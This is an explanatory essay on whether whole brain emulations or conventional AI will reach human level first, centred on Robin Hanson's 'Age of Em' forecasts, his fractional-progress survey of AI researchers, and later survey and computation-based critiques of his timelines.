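# Brain emulation or conventional AI first: forecasts of decades against forecasts of a century

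## What is an emulation-driven era, and why does its date matter?

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet built one of a human brain. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a future in which emulated humans, which he calls "ems", do nearly all the work. An emulation-driven era is a period in which ems do most of the work and drive economic growth.

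The scenario depends on timing. Hanson expected ems to arrive long before human-level conventional AI, which engineers build through programming and machine learning rather than by copying a brain. The typical AI researcher who answered a survey in those years gave a date for human-level AI early enough to reverse that order. If the researchers were right, the era may be very short or may never begin.

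### From a brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the technical roadmap that later work still uses. It splits the task into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on a large enough computer.

Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them.

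A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one fires. Modellers therefore give each neuron a set of equations and estimate the parameters from recordings of living brains or from the structure and chemistry of the tissue. They also need rules for plasticity, the changes in connections between neurons through which a brain learns, because an em without plasticity could not learn a new job.

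The last step is to run the model, linked to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensory input and carries out movements. Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP) and computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible model neurons would take about 10^19 FLOP/s, or some 20,000 graphics processors, which would spend most of their time moving data.

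"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation", and Sandberg and Bostrom define both formally. Suppose a brain's state x(t) changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X(t) and rule F, simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this definition of emulation is too strict, because brains are probably chaotic and even a near-perfect copy would drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

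Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

Emulation also differs from conventional AI in how much its builders have to understand. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it to porting software, which means moving an existing program to a new machine. A programmer with a good grasp of the program's language can port it without knowing how the program works. Similarly, emulating a brain requires a good model of how each type of cell handles signals. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that emulation requires little understanding of the whole system, but add that some is needed, if only to know which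 data matter and whether the result is right.

### Hanson's scenario in outline

Ems are computer files, so their owners can copy them. Hanson's 1994 paper shows how this affects wages, using the example of an em who is a contract lawyer. She agrees to a new copy whenever that copy could earn enough to make its life worth living, even after repaying a loan for its hardware. Copying then continues until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest level that any such em will accept. A handful of willing people is enough, since each can become millions of workers. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that once a thousand humans have become ems and compete for jobs, and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and utilities. Biological humans lose their jobs and live off investments.

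Ems can also run at different speeds. Hanson guesses that a typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, experiencing close to three years in one calendar day. He explained the figure in an interview, Future Thinkers' *FTP030*. Ems want to fit a career of perhaps a century into the period before their skills go out of date, so they have reason to run fast. But an em running much faster than this would notice the delay in signals from the other side of its city.

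That period is short because the em economy grows so quickly. Hanson (2015), in *Brain emulation economies*, gives rough doubling times (how long an economy takes to double in size) of a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years for the industrial world. Scarce land limited growth in the farming era, and scarce skilled labour limits it in the industrial era. Factories could make ems as fast as they make machines, and without the labour limit Hanson thinks output could double every month or faster. Extending the historical sequence by one step gives the same figure. This is a use of the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. The sequence is weak evidence by itself because it includes only three earlier eras.

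By similar reasoning, Hanson expects the whole era to last a year or two of clock time, which a typical em would experience as 1,000 to 2,000 years. He does not claim to know what will follow.

### Four dates that forecasts often run together

A forecast for "brain emulation" may refer to the first human emulation or to when emulation becomes cheap, which could be decades later.

Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and with an error of 20 to 50 years. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, answering *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), predicted November 2073. A first human emulation could mean two things. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns as humans in general do, from an individual emulation,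 which keeps most of one person's memories and skills. Schons expects the first ones to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. The economy Hanson describes depends on individual emulations, because employers want to copy somebody who is already very good at a job.

The era begins when emulation becomes cheap. Hanson's threshold is that renting an em costs substantially less than a human's subsistence wage. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said the era starts when ems are cheap enough to displace humans on almost all jobs. The first em will probably cost far more than that. Metaculus forecasters put one subjective hour of its running time at about $7,620, with a range from $138 to $381,000. At the central figure, a working year of 2,000 hours would cost about $15 million. Reaching about $7 an hour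 would take a thousandfold reduction, or ten halvings. If costs halved every two years, cheap emulation would come twenty years after the first emulation.

Human-level conventional AI is AI that can do roughly every mental task a human can, but surveys define it differently, and the wording changes the answers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (as quoted in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2017) used a stricter definition, which required unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

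Economic transformation is also a separate event. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the farming or industrial revolution did. It might come before AI matches humans at everything, if the tasks it can do are the ones that limit growth, or later, if firms and governments are slow to adopt it. The 352 researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming workers at every task within 45 years, yet they put full automation of labour 122 years away. Some of that gap may reflect real expectations of slow adoption, but some surely comes from how the questions were framed, because employers would have little reason to wait 77 years to adopt machines that do every task better and more cheaply.

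### Why the order matters more than any one date

Hanson has estimated that ems will arrive within roughly a century, but he has written that this estimate is not central to his argument. His scenario requires ems to arrive before human-level conventional AI, so it could still hold if ems took five hundred years, but not if they arrived in 2045 and human-level AI had arrived in 2040. The scenario depends on the gap between cheap emulation and human-level conventional AI, which calendar years measure poorly because research speeds up with the economy. Once an economy doubles every month, research that would have taken centuries at today's pace may take a year or so. Hanson can therefore expect ems to have a very long lead at today's pace of research and still expect their era to be very brief in calendar time.

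In the first scenario, which is Hanson's, cheap emulation comes well before human-level AI. He assumes that when emulations arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities, so the only substitute employers have for a human mind is a copy of one. Wages, cities and politics then have time to settle into the forms he describes.

If emulation arrives only shortly before human-level conventional AI, much depends on how quickly the em economy grows. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the em revolution could take as little as five years once it begins. If conventional AI reached human level during those five years, employers would have a second supply of copyable labour before ems had displaced most people. But an economy that doubles monthly grows about four thousand times larger in a year, so a lead of two calendar years could contain a full em era if ems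 were cheap from the start. Emulation research may itself shorten the lead. Sandberg and Bostrom list neuromorphic engineering among its by-products, and this could yield neuromorphic AI, which borrows brain mechanisms without copying any particular person's brain.

If AI comes before emulation, the em economy loses its reason to exist. Hanson told Klein that his book analyses a world in which ems are "the first kind of cheap human level AI". If AI workers already existed, new ems would have to compete with them on price. Part of the book's economics would still apply, since any software worker can be copied, and competition would push its price towards the cost of hardware. Most of the social detail would not apply, because it depends on workers with human motives, who form clans with their own copies, take pride in their work and retire. People might still build ems for medicine or research,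 or to outlive their bodies.

Metaculus forecasters think conventional AI will almost certainly arrive before brain emulation. In October 2025, 434 of them gave emulation a 1.3% chance of coming first on *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), a question the site opened a few months after Hanson's book appeared. This figure is weaker evidence against Hanson than it looks, because under the terms in *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, the question resolves as ambiguous if neither technology exists by 2060. If emulations arrived in 2110 and conventional AI in 2300, Hanson would be right, but the forecasts would not be scored.

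Perhaps neither technology will arrive this century, which would postpone the scenario without refuting it. Hanson's estimate of a century, counted from 2016, runs to about 2116, so a first em in the early 2100s would fit his forecast and would surprise the AI researchers much more than it would surprise him.

### The dispute in 2016

The blogger Scott Alexander set out the disagreement in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), published days before the book. Hanson expected emulation in about a century. For conventional AI he relied on fractional-progress estimates, in which an expert guesses what share of the distance to human-level ability a field has covered. AI researchers he met typically estimated that their field had covered 5 to 10% of it in twenty years, which at a constant pace implies two to four centuries for the whole distance. Alexander pointed out that AI researchers in surveys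 generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years.

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll of four groups of experts was the main survey available. Its combined median gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The estimate of 45 years in Grace and colleagues' survey, published the year after the book, points to the early 2060s.

Both sides could accept the same date for emulation, so they disagreed almost entirely about when conventional AI would arrive. If ems arrive in about 2116, conventional AI would come one to three centuries after them by Hanson's figures, but 55 to 75 years before them by the surveys. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post from the week after Hanson's book came out, called slow progress in conventional AI one of the book's most important assumptions. Alexander objected partly that Hanson applied uneven standards, because he set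 aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers but took his date for emulation from a few enthusiastic futurists and asked no neuroscientists.

Hanson still placed human-level AI a century or more away when he spoke to Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*. In a later article, *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he made the milder claim that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. Forecast dates on the other side have moved much closer. In early 2026, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a leading developer would rather keep than its entire human software engineering staff.

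## Why did Robin Hanson expect emulations before conventional AI?

Before he became an economist, Hanson spent the years from 1985 to 1993 as an AI researcher, first at the aerospace company Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames centre. He never thought conventional AI impossible. He thought it would take centuries, and that copying a brain would let engineers avoid most of the work. Set out in steps, his argument runs like this:

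1. Human intelligence consists of a great many separate tools, few of them fully general, so engineers will have to reproduce it piece by piece.
2. Researchers with at least twenty years in a subfield of AI typically say that it covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in that time, without speeding up.
3. At that pace, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years.
4. Emulation copies the tools that a brain already has. It needs better computers, scans and cell models, all of which could plausibly be good enough within about a century, and it needs no theory of intelligence.
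5. Emulation will therefore probably come first.

Hanson's conclusion is a judgement of odds. The writer Calum Chace, reviewing *The Age of Em*, called Hanson's view of AI dogmatic. Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he was only estimating which of two events would happen first, and that Chace was doing the same but had reached the opposite result. In a talk about the book, Hanson said emulation was not obviously going to happen but was "plausible enough to be worth considering".

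### The twenty-year question

The percentages come from an informal survey that began at a conference. In 2012 Hanson presented a paper at UAI, a meeting for researchers who apply probability to AI, 21 years after his first paper at a major AI conference. *AI Progress Estimate* describes the demonstration that impressed him most there, a system that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 2,247 video-sentence pairs. They called the sentence true in 27% of cases, and in 8% they thought it described something important in the video. Hanson considered this good work on a very hard problem.

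Hanson guessed that, in the areas of AI he knew best, research had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability from where it stood twenty years earlier. He had noticed no acceleration. A few other people at the conference with twenty years' experience roughly agreed.

Over the next five years he asked senior researchers the question whenever he met them, and added their answers to his post. About fifteen people answered. He asked them to judge their subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because he thought they could otherwise define it in hindsight by the areas that happened to have done well.

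| Researcher and year | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer listed |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer listed |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint solving | Past human level 20 years earlier | No answer listed |
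| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | None in particular | 5% | No answer listed |
| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
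| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations humans can follow | Under 0.5% | No answer listed |

Kautz also said constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet a set of conditions, had been at human level twenty years earlier and had since surpassed it. Peter Norvig gave no percentage, but he agreed with Cardie and Faltings. He said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while answering deeper questions remained a long way off.

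Eight of the fourteen people Hanson names gave a figure between 5 and 10%, so his summary of the typical answer is fair. His summary of the pace is less fair. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* tabulates the answers. Its introduction mentions only one person who saw acceleration, but its table marks four. Three of them answered in 2015 or 2016 and said progress had sped up in the previous two to five years. Hanson kept using the phrase "no noticeable acceleration" in his talk, but it describes the answers from 2012 better than those from 2016.

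### From a percentage to a number of years

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps up that pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. This gives 200 years if the fraction is 0.10 and 400 years if it is 0.05.

The distance is measured from where the field stood twenty years before the question, so twenty of those years have already passed. That leaves 180 to 380 years from 2012, which puts human-level AI somewhere between 2192 and 2392. Hanson was less precise in his original post, writing only that there is probably "at least a century to go", and perhaps a great many centuries.

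Among the unusual answers, Cardie's 20% implies a century for language processing, while Dollar's figure implies more than two thousand years for robotic grasping. A machine that can do everything a person can would need the slow subfields as well as the fast ones, so success at constraint solving does little to bring the date forward. These estimates assume a constant pace of progress, which critics dispute.

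### Why he did not just ask for a date

Hanson accepts that AI researchers who name a date usually put human-level AI 40 or 50 years away. He thinks no one should believe them, because their answers change with the wording of the question. He argued this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in September 2019, citing a survey in which researchers put the loss of most jobs about twice as far away as machines that can do almost everything.

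The 77-year gap in the survey by Grace and colleagues was wider than he remembered. Alexander points out in *SSC Journal Club* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that individual researchers also disagreed widely. Several thought human-level AI was practically certain by 2035, and others gave it a chance of 20% or less by 2100.

Hanson explains the inconsistency with construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. When people think about something distant and abstract, they rely confidently on simple theories and overlook messy details. When they think about something close at hand, they see the obstacles. In Hanson's example, people may feel sure they will have a happy marriage but unsure how next week will go with the person they are dating, although a happy marriage is made of such weeks. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive calls for the distant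 kind of thinking, whereas researchers asked about the last twenty years in their own specialism think of its unsolved problems.

Researchers in the same survey put a machine-written bestseller 26 years away and the automation of AI research 80 years away, later than any other task on the list. Slate Star Codex suggests that they knew in detail how hard their own job was but had only a vague idea of how hard a novelist's was. This supports Hanson's claim that familiarity lengthens estimates, but the longer estimates may not be more accurate, because specialists may be slow to notice when a new method makes their old obstacles irrelevant.

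Hanson said his method, which uses past progress to predict future progress, applies only while researchers work on similar problems with similar tools and incentives.

### Earlier booms

Hanson's distrust of excitement about AI comes partly from his own experience. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he recalls reading an article by the AI researcher Doug Lenat in about 1983, leaving a physics doctorate at the University of Chicago and moving to Silicon Valley to work on AI. A few years later he wrote a parable about a kingdom short of gold. Its experts drive bulldozers across a field because the field is flat and near the freeway, while a few prospectors with pans find some gold in the hills. He had lost faith in how institutions did research but still expected AI soon, and he ended the parable by insisting that the gold was there.

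He later concluded that he had joined one of a long series of booms. In the 2019 conversation he named others in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1990s. Each time, people pointed to demonstrations of machines doing things no machine had done before. He said that most of the earlier booms also had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, which others had cited to argue that the latest boom was different. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, was a bigger jump than steady progress would produce, but he thought it was no bigger than other jumps in the previous seventy years of computing.

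This record is a good reason not to infer much from an impressive demonstration. But the record cannot show that a particular boom will fail, because a boom that led to human-level AI would presumably also start with impressive demonstrations.

Hanson also explains how machines could improve enormously and still replace few workers. Each job has a threshold of ability at which a machine can take it over. He supposes that these thresholds lie fairly evenly across many orders of magnitude, so exponential progress in machines would change the labour market slowly and steadily. As an invented example, if the thresholds spanned twenty factors of ten and machines became ten times better every five years, machines would take over 5% of jobs in each five-year period, and the last jobs would go after a century.

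Hanson watches what people pay for. In his article from the GPT-3 period, he observed that the world spends far more on human workers than on machines, far more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI. He thought the time to worry about displacement would come when AI's share of that spending was high, and it had been rising very slowly from a very low level.

### Many small tools

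A sudden breakthrough would ruin any forecast that extrapolates from past progress, so Hanson needs a reason to think one unlikely. He frames this in terms of "lumpiness", the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about 1 in 200 each year, or 14% over thirty years. If it depends on thousands of small advances, their timing averages out. Hanson said the whole might then take 10% more or less time than expected, which leaves almost no chance of finishing within thirty years.

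Hanson thinks the evidence favours small advances. The best locomotives since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly, with no single jump accounting for much of the total. Most of what people learn at school or at work is specific tools. In every academic field, including mathematics, citations follow about the same distribution, and the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. Citations are only an indirect measure, because how often researchers refer to a paper may have little to do with how much it improves a machine.

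People who expect a breakthrough can answer that AI researchers have found only small pieces because they have not yet reached the big ones. Hanson told AI Impacts that this is true only if intelligence is fundamentally simple, and that he sees no good reason to believe it is. He suspects that academics like the idea of simple intelligence because they picture intelligence as whatever made the mathematician John von Neumann brilliant, and imagine that he had five things other people lacked rather than a hundred thousand.

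His interviewers raised the human brain as a possible counterexample, since humans achieved far more than chimpanzees with a rather similar brain. Hanson accepts the explanation that humans crossed a threshold for cultural evolution. Modest improvements in watching others, copying them and controlling fine movements let people accumulate knowledge over generations, without any new brain architecture. A reader might draw the opposite lesson, because on his account some modest changes had enormous consequences. Hanson said he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and in particular evidence of an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

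### Why emulation looked easier to forecast

If intelligence consists of a hundred thousand tools, conventional AI researchers have to reinvent all the important ones. A brain scan would capture them together, whether or not anyone understood them. Hanson had made this point since 1994, and he used it to turn his pessimism about AI into an argument for emulation.

In the talk, Hanson named the same three requirements as Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap: scans, models of the brain's cells, and computers. None was good enough at the time, but he thought all three could plausibly become good enough within about a century.

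Emulation is easier to forecast because it has a list of missing parts. An engineer can track the price of computation, or the volume of tissue a microscope images in a day, and compare it with what a whole human brain would need. Conventional AI has no agreed list, and Hanson admitted in 2019 that nobody has a good sense of how much research human-level AI still requires.

The largest uncertainty is how much detail a model of the brain must include. If modellers have to represent the workings of each cell in detail, they will take longer to build the models and wait longer for computers that can run them cheaply. Hanson judged that even the worst case would take roughly a century. That judgement is weakest for the cell models, because computing has a long record of falling prices, but no comparable record shows when neuroscientists will have an adequate model of every cell type. Alexander's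 complaint that Hanson asked no neuroscientists matters most here.

Hanson thought crude emulations would not be enough to start the new era. Chace expected a series of approximations to the person scanned. Hanson agreed that imperfect emulations would come first, but thought employers would have little use for them. He pointed out that a person on recreational drugs is a very good emulation of the same person sober, but is worth much less in most jobs.

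The history of economic growth gave Hanson another reason to expect emulations first. Extending the sequence of foraging, farming and industry, he projected a transition to much faster growth "sometime in the next century or so". He thought emulations could arrive in time to cause it, but conventional AI would arrive too late if researchers kept to their past pace. A grand theory of intelligence might speed them up, but he doubted that anyone would find one.

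### How his view has moved

Hanson's reasoning changed little between 2012 and 2019. Bergal, one of his two interviewers in 2019, thought Hanson's long timeline for AI explained much of his disagreement with people who work on AI risk.

Hanson gave a more exact date in the GPT-3 period, when an article's editors asked for the year by which he was 50% confident that a machine would match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain. He answered roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty. He was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years" and offered to bet on it.

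In that article he treated emulations as one possible kind of human-level AI, so 2150 is his median for whichever kind arrives first. His median for emulation alone can be no earlier than 2150, which is more than thirty years past the end of the century he had allowed in 2016. When he said emulation was "a bit more likely" to be first, he was comparing it only with AI based on language models, not with all conventional AI. Such mild wording suggests that he no longer expected ems to lead by a century or more.

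Hanson's date for the next economic transition also became less precise. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects it "sometime in the next few centuries". Conventional AI could arrive in that time even at a rate of 5 to 10% every twenty years, so the growth record is no longer a reason to expect emulation to cause the transition.

Hanson also discussed ems and language models on the podcast Cognitive Revolution. The episode's topic list includes "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years" and "A several century innovation pause". The producers wrote these headings, which don't include probabilities. Hanson may have been forecasting that human-level AI will arrive either before innovation stalls or long afterwards.

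The Overcoming Bias posts from September and October 2026 are mostly about culture and morality. In the one about AI, *Beware Othering AIs* (25 September), Hanson objects to the belief that AIs are barbarians by nature and that people will be safe only if they enslave them. He compares AIs to children, writing that "we are making and growing AIs in our own image, giving them our culture". They may need discipline while immature, he writes, but "eventually they can be free". He gives no date for human-level AI and does not compare its prospects with those of emulation, so it is unclear whether he still stands by 2150.

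## Can researchers' sense of progress be turned into a date?

Hanson turned researchers' impressions into a date by dividing twenty years by the fraction of the distance they thought they had covered in that time. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on who answers the question. The method also assumes progress will continue at the same pace.

### The same question in a larger survey

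In 2016 AI Impacts put a version of Hanson's question to machine learning researchers, as part of the survey by Grace and colleagues. Hanson had fixed the period at twenty years. AI Impacts instead asked each researcher how long they had worked in their area, and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered since they started. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) compares the answers with Hanson's and counts every estimate from 2020. (HLAI stands for human-level AI.)

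If someone has worked in an area for *T* years and thinks the area covered a fraction *f* of the distance to human level in that time, the whole distance takes *T*/*f* years at that pace. Subtracting *T* gives the years left in 2016, and subtracting four more gives the years left in 2020. For example, if a researcher with six years' experience answered 20%, the whole distance would take 30 years, of which 24 remained in 2016 and 20 in 2020. AI Impacts left out answers of 100% or more because it wanted to know about areas that had not yet reached human level, which left 107 of 111 answers.

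| Who answered | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
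| 2016 survey, narrower subfields | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

Hanson's sample puts human-level AI ten times as far away as the larger survey does, but rounding alone could move his date by a century or more. His respondents mostly answered in round numbers, and someone who says "5%" in conversation probably doesn't mean to rule out 7%. An answer of 5% given in 2012, such as Melanie Mitchell's on analogical reasoning, implies 400 years in all, or 372 from 2020. An answer of 7% in the same year would imply 258 years from 2020, and 10% would imply 172.

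The twelve-year gap between the last two rows of the table deserves little weight. People who named machine learning as a whole implied an earlier date than those who named one of its subfields, but the whole field can hardly reach human level before its subfields do. The two groups also add up to 139 answers, although there were only 107 in total.

AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It could come later if a machine needs the slow subfields too, as Hanson believes, or sooner if a few subfields are enough.

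The survey also weakens Hanson's case for asking about past progress rather than for a date. He expected the direct question to produce much shorter timelines. But when AI Impacts asked the 2016 respondents directly, their median was 40 years, or 36 from 2020, exactly what their fractions implied. Some of that agreement may be luck, since other ways of asking for a date gave different results. Still, the median here depended far more on who was asked than on which of the two questions they answered.

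### What experience adds

In an email to AI Impacts in February 2020, Hanson attributed the difference to his having asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and he suggested limiting the larger sample in the same way. Doing so raises its median from 36 years to 142.

If cheap emulation arrives in about 2116, a century after Hanson's book, the 142-year estimate puts conventional AI later, in 2162, but the estimate from people with at least ten years' experience puts it slightly earlier, in 2106. Hanson's prediction that emulation comes first therefore depends on trusting the most experienced researchers in particular, and there were only eight of them. With so few answers, one or two different respondents might have moved the median by decades. The trend towards longer estimates with more experience is better supported than the 142-year figure, because estimates also lengthen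 between the 69 people with under ten years' experience and the 38 with more.

Experience explains only part of the difference, since 142 is still far short of 372. The choice of subfields may explain some of the rest. AI Impacts surveyed only machine learning researchers, whereas Hanson also asked about areas such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. If human-level AI needs progress in those areas, the AI Impacts survey left out some of the hard parts.

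Longer experience may lead to longer estimates because people who have worked on many problems know how much remains unsolved after one success, as Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019. In the 1960s, he said, researchers thought that a machine able to play chess could do anything. An experienced researcher looking at the Go program AlphaGo can list the simplifying assumptions that made its problem easier, whereas a newcomer is more likely to conclude that human-level AI is close.

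Acceleration would produce the same pattern even if everyone judged progress perfectly. Suppose a field's ability doubles every ten years and now stands at 20% of human level. Someone who started twenty years ago, when it stood at 5%, has seen it gain 15 points, or 0.75 a year. At that rate, the remaining 80 points would take 107 years. Someone who started five years ago, when it stood at about 14%, has seen it gain nearly 1.2 points a year and would expect to wait 68 years. If the doubling continues, the field will reach human level in 23 years, so both people are far too pessimistic, the more experienced one especially.

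In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it. That fits the example, but acceleration probably doesn't fully explain why veterans give longer estimates than newcomers. Veterans' estimates in the survey, counting from 2016, were about five times as long as newcomers', compared with about one and a half times in the example. Veterans may also judge the problem to be harder, as Hanson says, or newcomers may overrate the advances they happen to have seen.

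Hanson's own respondents disagreed about whether progress was speeding up. In the 2020 comparison, four of the nine who answered (44%) saw acceleration, three saw a steady pace and two saw a slowdown. The introduction to the older AI Impacts page mentions only one who saw acceleration. Another six people gave no answer, or Hanson may not have asked them. These answers give little support to the assumption of a constant pace, on which the division relies.

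If the recent acceleration continues, every estimate in the table is probably too long. If it is temporary, the veterans' longer average may be the better guide. Judging which is more likely requires some idea of what has driven the progress.

### A savings account and a very large computer

In July 2021 Mark Xu published an argument, drawn from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, that Hanson's extrapolation leads to an absurd result. It starts with a savings account in which one dollar grows at 10% a year. The balance takes about 217 years to reach $1 billion and about 241 to reach $10 billion. A saver who reached $1 billion, a tenth of the target, and multiplied the time elapsed by ten would expect the whole process to take 2,174 years, although the remaining $9 billion will take only another 24.

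The saver would get the right answer by counting tenfold increases. Reaching ten dollars is one of the ten increases needed, or a tenth of the way. That takes just over 24 years, so the whole process takes 241. A linear extrapolation works only if the measure of progress rises steadily with time, and nobody knows whether a researcher's estimate of "5% of the way" does.

Xu and Shulman doubt that researchers' sense of progress can be turned into a date, because AI research has used rapidly growing amounts of computation. If computation grew about a thousandfold during the twenty years in which a field covered 5% of the distance, assuming the same pace in future means assuming that computation will keep growing as fast. To estimate how much computation would eventually be available, they assumed that spending on the largest training run, the computation used to produce one AI system, would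 grow with the world economy at 3.5% a year, and that the price of computation would keep falling tenfold every 7.7 years, as it had historically. They started from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

| | After 372 years | After 142 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | 10^5 | 10^2 |
| Growth in computation per dollar | 10^48 | 10^18 |
| Growth in computation for one run | 10^53 | 10^20 |
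| Size of the run, in FLOP | 10^76 | 10^43 |

The figures are rounded down to a power of ten. They are also conservative in assuming that AI will take a constant share of the economy, since spending on the largest models had been growing much faster than the economy.

Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, all the sunlight that has reached the Earth in 4.5 billion years would supply enough energy for about 10^55 erasures. A training run of 10^76 FLOP would need more than 10^20 times that much energy, even if each floating-point operation erased only one bit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle get round the limit, but nobody would plan a research programme on the assumption that it will.

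More practical estimates are far lower still. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that chip production could allow a training run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could improve by about two factors of ten with current kinds of technology, and six if engineers approach Landauer's limit. Forethought counts operations per joule, not per dollar, so its figures are only loosely comparable with Xu and Shulman's 48 factors of ten, but they are enough to show that the price of computation cannot keep falling at its past rate for another 372 years.

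Physical limits alone do not refute Hanson, though. If hardware stops improving and each 5% of progress needs another thousandfold increase in computation, human-level AI would take even longer than he estimated, or never arrive. Xu and Shulman also need the premise that human-level AI cannot require anything like 10^76 FLOP. Their evidence is that all of evolution on Earth, which produced human intelligence, involved vastly less computation. A research method that needed so much more than blind natural selection would be extraordinarily bad. They conclude that researchers' sense of progress must speed up as resources grow, with the last few tenfold increases in computation bringing much more perceived progress than the first few.

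They use chimpanzees as an example of how this might happen. Human brains contain less than ten times as much tissue as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's history had passed. Yet a researcher who built an AI as capable as a chimpanzee would probably not say it was 90% of the way to human level. Hanson attributes the difference between the species to a threshold for cultural evolution. His explanation fits theirs rather well, since in both a small change near the end has very large effects.

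The argument is weaker against the 142-year estimate. That estimate implies 10^43 FLOP, which Xu and Shulman called more arguable but still extremely high. This is roughly the scale of evolution, without the savings they would expect from deliberate design.

Xu and Shulman also saw a problem with the short estimates. Over several recent years, the computation used in the largest deep learning runs had grown tenfold a year, mainly because companies were spending more. Thirty more years at that rate would multiply it by 10^30, which no economy could pay for. A researcher who extrapolates from those years is therefore relying on a growth rate that must fall. Xu and Shulman still expected perceived progress to accelerate near human level, but their argument alone doesn't establish a date.

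### Could ideas be the limit?

Hanson could answer this objection by denying that computation is the bottleneck. Perhaps researchers would not know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computers. It would then not be absurd for computers to become much more powerful than necessary while people slowly worked out what to run on them. This would fit his view that intelligence consists of a great many separate tools.

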